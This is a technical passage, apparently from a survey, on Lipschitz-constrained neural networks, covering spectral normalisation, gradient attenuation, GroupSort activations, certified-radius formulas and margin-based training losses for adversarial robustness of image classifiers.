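A loose bound makes the certified radius too small. If the product bound is 1 and the true constant is 0.1, the certified radius is a tenth of what the true constant would justify. Better estimators can recover some of that radius after training without changing the weights or predictions.

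The other problem arises during training, and no estimator can undo it afterwards. Spectral normalisation limits the product bound, so the network may end up far less sensitive than the limit allows. For example, f with b = −1 already has a slope of at most 1. Normalising its two matrices divides each by √2, and with the biases scaled to match, the slope drops to at most ½. The lower slope does no harm in itself, because rescaling all the scores leaves the certified radius unchanged. The harm comes from training under the cap, because the network may learn weights that align its layers to produce large enough scores, instead of weights that separate the classes better.

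Random networks show how large this effect can be at the start of training. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* proves that, with a common initialisation and no biases, the part of the network before the last layer has a Lipschitz constant below a fixed number if the layers are wide enough for the depth. But each wide square matrix in such a network has a spectral norm of about 2.83. Normalising 20 of them divides the output by 2.83²⁰, or about a billion, so the network starts out with roughly a billionth of the sensitivity that the cap permits. Training then changes the weights, and we can't tell from this calculation how much of the lost sensitivity it restores.

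Fazlyab and colleagues warn that a sequence of 1-Lipschitz layers can contract too much, and argue that using a more accurate bound during training prevents excessive regularisation. Kuang and colleagues defend the product bound, arguing that a large network can represent nearly the same function with many different weights, so penalising the product bound can push the network towards weights for which the bound is tight. For a chain of square matrices that together compute the identity, they prove that the smallest possible product bound equals the true Lipschitz constant, 1.

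They also tested the idea on MNIST by training classifiers under limits from 10 to 100 on the Lipschitz constant. At the limit of 10, ReLU networks with a penalised product bound had a training error 7.5 times that of Sandwich, an architecture built on LipSDP's tighter bound. At 100, their training error was slightly lower than Sandwich's. The product bound seems to raise training error most when the limit is strict, although the two methods differ in more than their bounds. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and limit, so the differences in training error hardly affected predictions on this easy task.

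Kuang and colleagues then replaced ReLU with an activation that turns each number x into the pair (cos x, sin x). The squares of its two slopes add up to 1, so it preserves the length of very small changes, and no unit stops responding to its input. With this activation and the product bound, they got the lowest training error at seven of the ten limits.

The activation mattered even more for autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Kuang and colleagues limited these to a Lipschitz constant of 1, measured in a distance that each network learned, and compared them with principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method that is also 1-Lipschitz. ReLU networks with the product bound reconstructed MNIST digits worse than PCA at four of five compression levels and tied at the fifth. Sandwich, despite its tighter bound, was worse than PCA at all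 five. The networks with the cosine and sine activation had errors 12 to 24% below PCA's, so in this task changing the activation helped more than tightening the bound.

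## The singular values that the cap leaves free

Spectral normalisation sets a layer's largest singular value to 1 but leaves the others free to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. One normalised layer may preserve the length of every change in its input, while another preserves only the component along one direction and erases the rest. Both have the same Lipschitz constant and contribute the same factor to the product bound, but the second passes on far less of the signal a classifier needs to tell classes apart.

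### Division, clipping and orthogonalisation

If a layer has singular values 10, 2 and 0.5, spectral normalisation divides them all by 10, giving 1, 0.2 and 0.05. Clipping lowers only the values above 1, giving 1, 1 and 0.5. Orthogonalisation sets all three to 1.

| Treatment | Singular values | Largest divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 2, 0.5 | 20 |
| Division | 1, 0.2, 0.05 | 20 |
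| Clipping at 1 | 1, 1, 0.5 | 2 |
| Orthogonalisation | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

All three treatments make the linear layer 1-Lipschitz. Only division weakens a direction that was already within the limit, by shrinking its singular value from 0.5 to 0.05. Its advantage is that it needs only the largest singular value, whereas the other two involve the whole spectrum.

*Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) points out that dividing the stored weights after each gradient step can also leave singular values below their best level within the cap. Suppose training pulls a layer towards the singular values 2 and 1, with a cap of 1. The best layer within the cap then has the values 1 and 1. A step from there that covers 10% of the distance to the target gives 1.1 and 1, and dividing by 1.1 turns these into 1 and 0.909. The second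 value keeps falling over the following steps and settles at 0.5, where each division cancels the gain from the step before it. Clipping after each step would have kept both values at 1.

Miyato and colleagues' version avoids this problem. It keeps the raw weights and divides them each time the network runs, so the gradient includes the effect of the division. In this example, training ends at 1 and 1. Li and colleagues found that dividing this way also works better in practice.

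Spectral normalisation allows all of a layer's singular values to equal 1, but Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) report in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that this rarely happens in trained networks. Leaving the smaller singular values free, which suited GAN discriminators, is therefore a drawback in a classifier that needs large score differences.

### Worst-case and typical sensitivity

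Compare two layers with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, P and Q, both with a largest singular value of 1. The other 99 values are all 0.01 in P and all 1 in Q. An attacker who knows the weights can send a change through either layer at full length. For a random change, the root-mean-square stretch is

√((1 + 99 × 0.01²) / 100) ≈ 0.1

in P and exactly 1 in Q. A test with random noise would rate P as ten times less sensitive than Q, although the worst case is the same.

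The stable rank of a matrix expresses this difference in one number. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The stable rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and is roughly the number of directions that the matrix stretches by an amount comparable to its maximum. It is 1.01 for P and 100 for Q. In a normalised layer with n inputs, the root-mean-square stretch of a random change to the input is √(stable rank / n).

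Spectral normalisation doesn't change a matrix's stable rank, because it divides every singular value by the same constant. The layer with singular values 10, 2 and 0.5 has a stable rank of 1.04 before and after normalisation. Clipping raises it to 2.25, and orthogonalisation raises it to 3.

Stable rank normalisation, which Sanyal, Torr and Dokania proposed in 2020, limits the stable rank as well as the spectral norm. It keeps the largest singular value and multiplies all the others by a common factor to bring the stable rank down to a target. With a target of 1.5, for example, the values 1, 1 and 0.5 become 1, 0.63 and 0.32. The method is meant to help networks generalise to unseen data. Because it shrinks the lower singular values, whereas orthogonalisation raises them, it does not help a classifier whose useful signals are already too weak.

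### Weak directions in a deep network

A single layer that shrinks changes along some directions to a third of their size does little damage, but the effect compounds with depth. After normalisation, the matrix W from the earlier examples has singular values of 1 and 1/3. Suppose ten such layers are stacked without activations, and each layer's weak output direction lines up with the next layer's weak input direction. A change along the weak direction is then multiplied by (1/3)¹⁰, or about 0.000017.

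Turning the layers against each other doesn't avoid the loss. If there is a quarter turn between each layer and the next, every direction passes through five strong and five weak stages:

| Arrangement of the ten layers | Largest singular value of the whole | Smallest singular value of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Weak directions aligned | 1 | 0.000017 |
| Quarter turn between layers | 0.0041 | 0.0041 |
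| All layers orthogonal | 1 | 1 |

The product of the two values is the same in the first two rows. For square matrices, the singular values of a chain always multiply to the product of all its layers' singular values, because determinants multiply. Alignment only affects how the loss is distributed among the chain's singular values. In the second row, the whole network is about 240 times less sensitive than the product bound of 1 allows.

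Shrinkage on this scale maps distinct inputs to nearly the same output. In the aligned chain, two inputs that are 1 apart along the weak direction produce outputs that are 0.000017 apart. Suppose the outputs are class scores and the network correctly assigns the two inputs to different classes. The difference between those classes' scores must then change sign from one input to the other. It can change by at most √2 times the distance between the outputs, so the two margins sum to at most 0.000024. With orthogonal layers, the limit would be 1.41.

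As always, scaling up the final scores would not improve the guarantee.

Some contraction is desirable. A classifier should give nearly the same output for two photographs of a cat in different light, and it can do this by shrinking the direction in which they differ. Contraction becomes a problem when a layer shrinks directions that carry information about the class, and a cap on the largest singular value does not prevent this.

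#### Gradient attenuation

The same shrinkage affects training. To update the early layers, the training algorithm passes the gradient of the error backwards through the network, multiplying it by the transpose of each weight matrix, which has the same singular values as the matrix itself. In the aligned chain, a gradient of length 1 along the weak direction therefore reaches the first layer with a length of 0.000017, and training can hardly adjust how that layer responds to the corresponding feature.

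Li and colleagues call this gradient norm attenuation. They note that a layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 cannot lengthen the gradient, so no later layer can make up for an earlier loss. The network's slope is then much smaller than the cap allows. One earlier method for convolutional networks divides each layer by its true norm. This bounds each layer tightly, but Li and colleagues say the networks tend to lose expressive power during training because singular values vanish.

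### Forcing the smallest singular value to zero

A very small singular value can cause failure in a network that has to solve equations. *Beyond NaN* (Wong, Kinsey and colleagues, 2022) studied networks whose early layers turn each input into a matrix A and a vector b, and whose final layer solves Ax = b for x. Solving for x divides by the singular values of A, so if the smallest is 0.05, an error in b can grow 20-fold. If the smallest is zero, the solver can break down and return "not a number".

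An attacker therefore looks for an input that makes A singular, with a smallest singular value of zero. The distance from A to the nearest singular matrix, measured by the spectral norm, equals A's smallest singular value. Targeting that nearest matrix failed in most of the tests because rounding errors kept the result from being exactly singular. Wong and colleagues had more success with a cruder target, a copy of A with one row or column set to zero. They used gradient descent to search for an input that would produce it.

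One test used an artificial task with 500 input numbers and a 50 × 50 matrix. Without any defence, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. It still found working inputs against all ten models whose largest singular value was limited. The limit also raised the average test loss from 4.43 to 14.51, although the results varied widely between models.

The paper's own defence raises any singular value below 1/B of the largest to that level. It blocked every attack tested, at B = 2, 10, 100 and 200. At B = 200, the average test loss was 3.93, slightly lower than with no defence.

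The upper limit's failure is expected, since dividing a singular value of zero still gives zero. But the experiment differs from spectral normalisation in a classifier. A is a matrix that the network computes afresh for each input, not a layer's stored weights, and Wong and colleagues do not specify how they limited its largest singular value. An ordinary classifier never has to invert its weight matrices, so a singular value of zero in one of them loses information but does not make the computation fail.

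### What ReLU takes away

Orthogonal weight matrices would end the attenuation if the layers were purely linear. But ReLU also attenuates the gradient, because a unit that is off passes none of it back. If half the units in a layer are off, chosen at random, the squared length of the gradient halves on average. Ten such layers shorten the gradient to about 1/32 of its original length, even if all their weight matrices are orthogonal.

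A ReLU network can avoid this loss only by keeping its units on, but a ReLU that is always on passes its input through unchanged. Anil and colleagues proved this limit for feedforward networks with a single output, layers of spectral norm at most 1, and an activation, such as ReLU, that acts on each unit separately, never decreases and is 1-Lipschitz. If the gradient of such a network has norm 1 at almost every input, the network is linear.

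The proof for ReLU starts from the last layer and works backwards:

1. The output is a weighted sum of the last hidden units. Let w be the list of weights. Its length is at most 1.
2. The network's slope at a given input is at most the length of w after replacing the weights of all units that are off with zero, because the earlier layers can't lengthen anything.
3. If the slope is 1, replacing those weights must not have shortened w. Every unit that is off therefore already had a weight of zero.
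4. This holds at almost every input, so all the units that affect the output are always on. For them, ReLU changes nothing, and the last two layers merge into one linear layer.
5. The same argument applies to the shortened network, until only a single linear layer is left.

The absolute value |x| is a simple function that falls foul of this theorem. Its slope is −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so its steepness is 1 everywhere except at zero, but it is not linear. The usual way to build it is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Both weight matrices in this network have a spectral norm of √2, and normalising them gives

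(1/√2) · ReLU(x/√2) + (1/√2) · ReLU(−x/√2) = |x|/2

which has only half the slope.

No other network with one hidden layer can do better under the cap. The slope changes at zero because some units switch on or off there. This change is at most the Euclidean norm of the incoming weights times that of the outgoing weights, and the cap keeps this product at or below 1. Going from −1 to 1 would require a change of 2. Greater depth helps, but by the theorem no depth reaches the full slope. Huster and colleagues had already proved a similar limit for networks whose layers are capped under the ℓ∞ norm.

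Anil and colleagues observed the same conflict in classifiers. They trained networks on MNIST with orthogonal weights, scaled so that each network's Lipschitz constant was at most 10. The steepest slopes of the ReLU network at the training images were closer to 8 than to 10. As they tightened the limit, more units stayed on for most images. In the worst case, about 10% were on for every image and so acted linearly. Anil and colleagues say it is unclear how much this reduces what the network can represent.

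### Sorting instead of cutting off

Their remedy is GroupSort, an activation that divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values within each group. It is called MaxMin when each group has two units and FullSort when a single group covers the whole layer. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so a change to the input that is too small to alter the order keeps its full length. Larger changes may shrink. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are √2 apart, but sorting makes them identical. GroupSort is therefore nonlinear and 1-Lipschitz, and it doesn't shrink gradients.

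A network with MaxMin can compute |x| exactly using two weight matrices that each have a spectral norm of 1. The first layer turns x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2). MaxMin puts the larger number first, which gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). The last layer multiplies these by 1/√2 and −1/√2 and adds the results to get |x|. The theorem about linear networks doesn't apply because MaxMin acts on pairs of units instead of on each unit separately.

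Anil and colleagues also proved that if such a network computes a function with a slope of 1 almost everywhere, one can make its weights orthogonal, by raising all the singular values of every weight matrix to 1, without changing the function. The gradient would lose length if it had any component along a weak direction, so it has none, and the strength of those directions makes no difference. Many classifiers don't need a slope of 1 everywhere, and orthogonality may restrict them. For instance, a square orthogonal layer can't suppress a noisy feature, so a later layer with fewer outputs has to drop it.

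Anil and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to measure what different activations can represent. This is the average distance the points of one distribution have to move to turn it into another. It also equals the largest difference any 1-Lipschitz function can create between its average outputs on the two distributions. In their test, one distribution is a single point and the other is spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 around it. The true distance is 1, and the function that attains it is a cone with a slope of 1. A capped network that reaches only 0.5 uses about half the slope available to it.

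| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Maxout | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Maxout, an older activation, passes on only the largest value in each group. FullSort did perfectly on this task, but Anil and colleagues found it harder to train than MaxMin in many cases. MaxMin has no advantage without a cap. In ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, it reached a test accuracy of 94.6%, compared with 95.3% for ReLU.

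#### Which functions capped networks can approximate

Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output arbitrarily closely on a closed and bounded set of inputs. Their proof doesn't cover spectral normalisation, because it limits the absolute row sums of every matrix after the first to 1. A row with the entries 1/√2 and 1/√2 has a spectral norm of 1 but an absolute row sum of about 1.41, which exceeds this limit.

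The proof places two networks side by side and takes the larger or smaller of their outputs, which involves stacking their first weight matrices. Stacking leaves the row sums unchanged but can raise the spectral norm from 1 to √2. Anil and colleagues left open whether the result holds under a cap on the spectral norm, though they had not found a function that such networks failed to approximate in practice. Brau and colleagues still caution that the result does not carry over directly to the ℓ2 setting of most certificates.

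Cohen, Huster and Cohen (2019), in *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks*, later proved that three layers are enough for universal Lipschitz approximation with FullSort under ℓ∞. In their experiments, two-layer networks failed to approximate a simple roof-shaped function with three flat faces. They suggest this is because a two-layer network sorts only once and then combines the sorted values with the same weights for every input.

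Tanielian, Sangnier and Biau (2021), in *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks*, derived limits on the size required, again with capped row sums. MaxMin networks can exactly represent any 1-Lipschitz function made of linear pieces. If there are m pieces and each covers a convex region, at most 3m² + m − 1 hidden units are needed, or 199 for eight pieces. For other 1-Lipschitz functions of d inputs between 0 and 1, their limit for an error of at most ε is proportional to

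(2√d / ε)^(d²)

For an error of 0.1, this expression is about 640,000 with two inputs and about 70 trillion with three. Smaller networks may well be enough, but this kind of guarantee has no practical use for an image with 3,072 numbers.

#### Residual networks with ReLU

Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a closed and bounded set. Brau and colleagues cite this result, which shows that the absolute value does not rule out ReLU for 1-Lipschitz networks.

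The shortcut in a convex potential layer can preserve steepness that ReLU alone would lose. The layer's one-number version, x − 2 ReLU(x), equals −|x|. For negative x, ReLU outputs zero and the shortcut passes x on with a slope of 1. For positive x, ReLU outputs x and the slope is 1 − 2 = −1, so neither side loses steepness. This doesn't contradict Anil and colleagues' theorem, which covers only chains without shortcuts.

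The theorem may not cover the common practice of adding spectral normalisation to an ordinary residual network, because the blocks of such a network have a Lipschitz bound of 2, not 1. Brau and colleagues add that, as far as they know, nobody has settled the case of several outputs. A classifier with two classes can use a single score, but one with ten classes normally produces ten. The theorem also proves only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

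### Spectral normalisation against control of the whole spectrum

Anil and colleagues compared spectral normalisation with orthogonalisation, using an iterative method by Björck and Bowie for the latter. They began with the cone task, using networks with three hidden layers of 512 units and a learning rate tuned for each method. The orthogonal networks fitted the cone better and needed fewer training steps, and their advantage grew with the number of inputs.

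They then trained GANs on MNIST and CIFAR-10, froze the generators, and used networks with three 720-unit layers to estimate the Wasserstein distance between generated and real images. Apart from sampling error, a 1-Lipschitz network cannot overestimate this distance, so a higher estimate is more accurate.

| Activation | MNIST, spectral normalisation | MNIST, orthogonal | CIFAR-10, spectral normalisation | CIFAR-10, orthogonal |
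|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.95 | 1.40 | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| Maxout | 1.20 | 1.95 | 1.40 | 1.76 |
| MaxMin | 1.36 | 2.16 | 1.62 | 2.08 |
| GroupSort, groups of 4 | 1.64 | 2.31 | 1.63 | 2.17 |
| GroupSort, groups of 9 | 1.70 | 2.31 | 1.41 | 2.23 |

Orthogonal weights raised the estimate in every row, by between 24% and 63%. The activation mattered about as much. On MNIST, a spectrally normalised network with sorting in groups of four did better than an orthogonal one with ReLU, and combining orthogonal weights with sorting gave the best results. Repeated runs varied by at most 0.07 either way.

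Weak directions do unusual harm in these tasks, because the best function for measuring a Wasserstein distance has a slope of 1 almost everywhere. They matter less in ordinary classification. Anil and colleagues also trained MNIST classifiers with three layers and 1,024 hidden units per layer. With ReLU, spectral normalisation and orthogonal weights both gave a test error of 1.54%. With MaxMin, the errors were 1.26% and 1.25% respectively. Spectral normalisation was slightly better with Maxout (1.26% against 1.43%) and with groups of four (1.32% against 1.43%). It was clearly worse only with FullSort, at 2.94% against 2.06%.

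This experiment may have understated the harm from attenuation. Anil and colleagues tried Lipschitz limits of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 for each of the two methods, and under a high limit even a network that uses little of its allowed slope can produce large score differences. A high limit does not hurt test accuracy, but it reduces the certified radius. The experiment measured only errors on unaltered images, so it does not show which method gives better guarantees. In separate robustness tests, the researchers capped the layers under ℓ∞ and did not compare the two methods. Networks with MaxMin had larger margins and higher accuracy on unaltered images than networks with ReLU in those tests.

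Li and colleagues extended the approach to convolutional networks, and provable guarantees were one of their main goals. They built convolutions whose singular values all equal 1 and combined them with activations that preserve the gradient's length. They object that dividing each kernel by the norm of the full convolution, as one version of spectral normalisation does, doesn't guarantee that gradients keep their length. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they report better provable robustness under ℓ2 than the best earlier methods whose guarantees hold with certainty. Their networks also gave higher Wasserstein estimates than competing designs. The advantage over earlier methods comes from the whole design, so it doesn't show how much the lower singular values contributed on their own.

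## Turning the bound into a robustness guarantee

To turn a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant into a certified radius under ℓ2, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, divided the margin by √2 times the bound:

certified radius = margin / (√2 · L)

Here L is any upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the network's map from pixels to raw scores (before softmax turns them into probabilities).

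To derive the formula, add a change δ to the input. Suppose that the predicted class's score changes by a and a rival's score changes by b. These are two entries of the output, so a² + b² is at most the squared length of the whole output change, which is at most L²‖δ‖². The predicted class's lead over the rival changes by a − b, and

(a − b)² = 2(a² + b²) − (a + b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²) ≤ 2L²‖δ‖²

The lead therefore shrinks by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖. Every lead starts out at least as large as the margin, so the predicted class cannot change while ‖δ‖ is less than the certified radius.

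With a margin of 0.5 and L = 1, the radius is 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.354. In the worst case, an input change of this length lowers the winning score by 0.25 and raises the runner-up's by 0.25, since √(0.25² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.354. There may be no input direction that has this effect, so the nearest adversarial example can be much further away. If L = 2, the certified radius for the same margin is only 0.177.

A two-class classifier can use a single score f and decide by its sign. To change the decision, a perturbation must move the score from f(x) to zero, so the certified radius is |f(x)|/L, without the √2.

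Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a sharper version that uses the last layer's weight rows for two classes, w₁ and w₂. One class's lead over the other can change by at most ‖w₁ − w₂‖ times the distance the last hidden layer's output moves. For example, the matrix with rows (0.707, 0.2) and (0.707, −0.2) has a spectral norm of 1, but its rows differ by only (0, 0.4). If the earlier layers are 1-Lipschitz and the margin is 0.1, the general formula certifies a radius of 0.071 and the sharper one 0.25. The layer is most sensitive to its first input, but that input changes both scores equally and so can't change their order. With more than two classes, the certified radius is the smallest of those computed for each rival, which may not be the runner-up's.

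### Why a small constant or a large margin proves little

Only the ratio of margin to constant enters the formula, and normalising a ReLU network after training leaves that ratio where it was. With matching changes to the biases, it only divides every score by the product of the layers' spectral norms, so every decision and every adversarial example stays where it was. (Each bias needs dividing by the product of all the norms up to its layer.)

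Here is the effect on a three-layer network with norms of 4, 5 and 10, for an image with a margin of 10 and a known adversarial example at a distance of 0.1:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 200 | 1 |
| Margin | 10 | 0.05 |
| Certified radius | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Distance to the adversarial example | 0.1 | 0.1 |

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2022) uses the same rescaling to defend Lipschitz limits. Any ordinary network can be rescaled to be 1-Lipschitz without changing its accuracy, so a limit of 1 does not by itself make a classifier less accurate or, by the same reasoning, more robust.

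Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, also consider dividing the weights after training. They call the results unsatisfactory because the range of the outputs shrinks by the product of the divisors, and they compare this to a loss of capacity that keeps the network from fitting its training data. The shrinkage doesn't change any of the network's decisions, so it can matter only during training. They conclude that the limit should apply during training.

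A large margin is no better as evidence of robustness on its own. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 but loses all of it within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz classifier has a margin of only 0.34, about 30 times smaller, but its certified radius is about 0.24, more than three times that distance. To lose its margin so quickly, the ResNet must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 10.2/(0.07 × √2), or about 100. This is one image, chosen as an illustration, but the comparison is fair to the ResNet because an attack on it may succeed at an even shorter distance than 0.07, whereas no attack on the other model can succeed within 0.24.

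### How training can turn the cap into robustness

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the scores of correct classes grow. Béthune and colleagues prove that if an unconstrained network drives this loss to zero, its Lipschitz constant goes to infinity. When they trained a convolutional network on MNIST, the spectral norm of its weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while validation accuracy stayed around 99%. This growth raises the margins and the sensitivity together, so it doesn't improve the certified radius.

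A cap on the slope prevents this. The network can then lower its loss only by using more of the slope it is allowed or by moving its decision boundary further from the training images. Moving the boundary does make the network more robust, and it is the main reason to expect spectral normalisation to help at all. How far the boundary moves depends on the loss function.

#### Temperature

For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, cross-entropy is

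log(1 + e^(−τ · y · f(x)))

where τ is a positive number that most software sets to 1. Béthune and colleagues call τ the temperature. (Other papers use that word for a number that divides the scores, which reverses its effect.) An unconstrained network can make up for any τ by scaling its weights, but a capped network can't, so for it τ works like the choice of a Lipschitz constant.

Suppose each image is a single number. Nine training images of class +1 lie at 0, and one image of class −1 lies at 1. A 1-Lipschitz score can differ by at most 1 between the two places. Minimising the total loss under this limit gives:

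| τ | Score at 0 (nine images, class +1) | Score at 1 (one image, class −1) | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.34 | 1.34 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.61 | −0.39 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.51 | −0.49 | 0 |

At τ = 1, and at any τ below about 2.8, the loss is lower if the classifier misclassifies the single image and gains larger scores on the other nine. At τ = 10, an image that is already safely on the right side adds almost nothing to the loss, so the misclassified image has more influence and the boundary shifts to lie between the two places. This shift reduces the certified radius of the other nine images from 2.34 to 0.61.

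A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. For the single image, the classifier at τ = 1 gives the wrong answer with a certified radius of 1.34, while the classifier at τ = 10 gives the right answer with a radius of only 0.39. Béthune and colleagues therefore count the radii of misclassified images as negative when they average a classifier's certified radii.

For very small τ, cross-entropy is almost a straight line, and training maximises this average almost regardless of the number of errors. Béthune and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can have an error rate arbitrarily close to 50% on some datasets, even though the classes don't overlap. They partly blame the default of τ = 1 for the poor accuracy that earlier work reported for 1-Lipschitz networks. With a better setting, one of their small networks reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10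 without residual connections, batch normalisation or dropout. Another reached 99.96% training accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random labels, so the Lipschitz constraint did not prevent memorisation.

Neither figure measures robustness. In the experiments, settings that raised accuracy lowered the share of images that stayed correctly classified at a given radius, and a higher τ required more training data to close the gap between training and validation accuracy. The networks also used orthogonal weights and sorting activations, so raising τ in a spectrally normalised ReLU network may help less.

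#### Losses that ask for a margin

Temperature influences the margins only indirectly. Other losses use a target radius ε, which corresponds to a margin of √2 · L · ε for a network with Lipschitz constant L. The simplest is the hinge loss, which penalises an image by the amount its margin falls short of the target and is zero once the margin reaches it.

In Lipschitz-margin training, Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2 · L · ε to the score of every class except the true one and then apply cross-entropy as usual. The true class must therefore outscore the others by more than this amount. Because L is recomputed from the weights at each step and gradients flow through it, training can lower the loss by making the network less sensitive, which shrinks the added term, as well as by raising the margin. If ε is too large, the loss is lowest when the network gives every image the same scores.

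On a small convolutional network, this raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. An attack on the ordinary network found adversarial changes with a median size of 0.97, so the new guarantee typically covered larger changes than those that had fooled the old network.

Tsuzuku and colleagues also compared their method, Lipschitz-margin training, with the spectral norm penalty of Yoshida and Miyato, using a 16-layer residual network on photographs of house numbers. Under attacks of ℓ2 size 0.5, the network was 20.4% accurate when trained with the penalty, about the same as with plain weight decay (21.0%), and 55.1% accurate with Lipschitz-margin training. Lipschitz-margin training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from about 98.3% to 96.4%. They say their loss did better under attack because it enlarges the margins and accounts for the scale factors of batch normalisation, which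 had cancelled the effect of the penalty. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes, but either would explain why penalising only the weight matrices achieved so little.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add an extra class that means "not certified". Its score is the highest that any rival could reach, relative to the predicted class, after an input change of size ε. Suppose L = 1 and the scores are 1.2, 0.7 and 0.1, so the margin is 0.5 as in the first example. For ε = 0.3, the extra class scores 0.7 + √2 × 0.3 ≈ 1.12, which is below 1.2, so the prediction stands. For ε = 0.4, it scores 1.27 and wins, so the classifier abstains. The switch happens at ε ≈ 0.354, the certified radius. During training the extra class is never the right answer, so ordinary cross-entropy penalises every image that is misclassified or uncertified. Leino and colleagues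 note that this avoids a drawback of Lipschitz-margin training, which lowers the true class's score relative to all rivals, including those whose boundaries are far away.

Prach and Lampert's loss subtracts a fixed offset from the true class's score, divides all the scores by a temperature t, and applies cross-entropy. With the scores above and an offset of √2 × 0.3, the true class's score drops from 1.2 to 0.78 and still leads narrowly. If t = 0.05, the true class gets a probability of 82%, and the loss is already fairly small. If t = 1, it gets only 41%, so training keeps increasing the margin well past the target. This agrees with Brau and colleagues' finding that a larger t improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

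Brau and colleagues describe two later refinements. EMMA sets a separate offset for each rival class, so the full distance applies only to the rival that is close. The logit-annealing loss puts less weight on images whose margin already comfortably exceeds the target, so training can focus on the others.

All these losses still act on the scores. Fazlyab and colleagues warn that a larger margin in the scores does not necessarily mean a larger distance in the input, because the network may change rapidly near the boundary. They therefore put the certified radius itself into the loss. For each rival class, they divide the predicted class's lead by a bound on how fast that lead can change, and the loss favours a large value for the smallest of these ratios on correctly classified images. In the last-layer example above, this loss would account for the lead's slow change and so would not require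 a larger margin than necessary.

### From ℓ2 to the largest change per pixel

Attack tests on CIFAR-10 usually limit the ℓ∞ change to 8/255. Changing all 3,072 numbers of an image by that much gives a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. With L = 1, an ℓ2 certificate against every change within that limit requires a margin above √2 × 1.74 ≈ 2.46, about five times the margin of 0.5 in the first example. That example's radius of 0.354 covers a change of only 0.354/√3072 ≈ 0.0064 in every number, or about 1.6 of an image file's 255 brightness steps. The radius of 36/255 that Leino and colleagues use for CIFAR-10 covers 0.65 of a step. A certificate at that radius therefore rules out many attacks that concentrate on a few pixels, but not one that shifts every pixel by a single step.

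The median radius of 1.02 in the experiment by Tsuzuku and colleagues shrinks to 0.036 in the same way. They acknowledge that another method, designed for ℓ∞, had certified a radius of 0.1 for more than 94% of images on the same network, though it needed far more computation.

One can also certify ℓ∞ robustness directly with a general formula from Brau and colleagues, which for ℓ∞ becomes margin/(2L), where L is the network's ℓ∞ constant. Spectral normalisation can leave this constant very large. A row of 3,072 weights, each equal to 1/√3072, has a spectral norm of 1 but an absolute row sum of 55.4, so it can amplify an ℓ∞ change by a factor of about 55. Leino and colleagues found that the product of the layers' ℓ∞ constants is a loose bound and kept to ℓ2. A good ℓ2 certificate is therefore weak support for a claim about ℓ∞ attacks, and anyone who needs ℓ∞ robustness is better served by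 a method designed for it.

### Is the Lipschitz idea at fault, or the way of bounding the constant?

Huster and colleagues (2018) argue that strong Lipschitz certificates are possible in principle, but that the usual method of bounding the constant layer by layer keeps ReLU networks from reaching them. Their claim is narrower than the paper's title, which refers to limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defence.

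Huster and colleagues support the first claim with a construction. If images of different classes are always more than c apart, a function can assign a score of 1 to each image of one class and −1 to each image of the other, with the score shrinking steadily to zero at a distance of c/2 from the image. This function has a Lipschitz constant of 2/c and certifies each of these images to a radius of c/2. On CIFAR-10, 95% of images are at least 4.58 away in ℓ2 from the nearest image of another class, which would allow a radius of 2.29. For MNIST the radius would be 2.03. Both radii were far larger than those certified at the time. Huster and colleagues admit that such a function would probably do badly on new images, since it is zero almost everywhere else.

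The same measurements show how much is lost by using an ℓ2 certificate against ℓ∞ attacks. The ℓ2 radius of 2.29 is only 1.3 times the 1.74 needed to cover changes of 8/255, whereas the corresponding ℓ∞ radius of 0.196 is more than six times 8/255.

For the second claim, they pointed out that the certificates in their experiments levelled off on the training images as well as the test images, and that extra layers helped only a little. This looked like underfitting, so they asked which functions a ReLU network can compute when the product of its layers' ℓ∞ constants is at most k. They proved that along any straight line through the input space, the sizes of all the changes in the output's slope, plus the steepness at both ends, add up to at most 2k, however many layers the network has.

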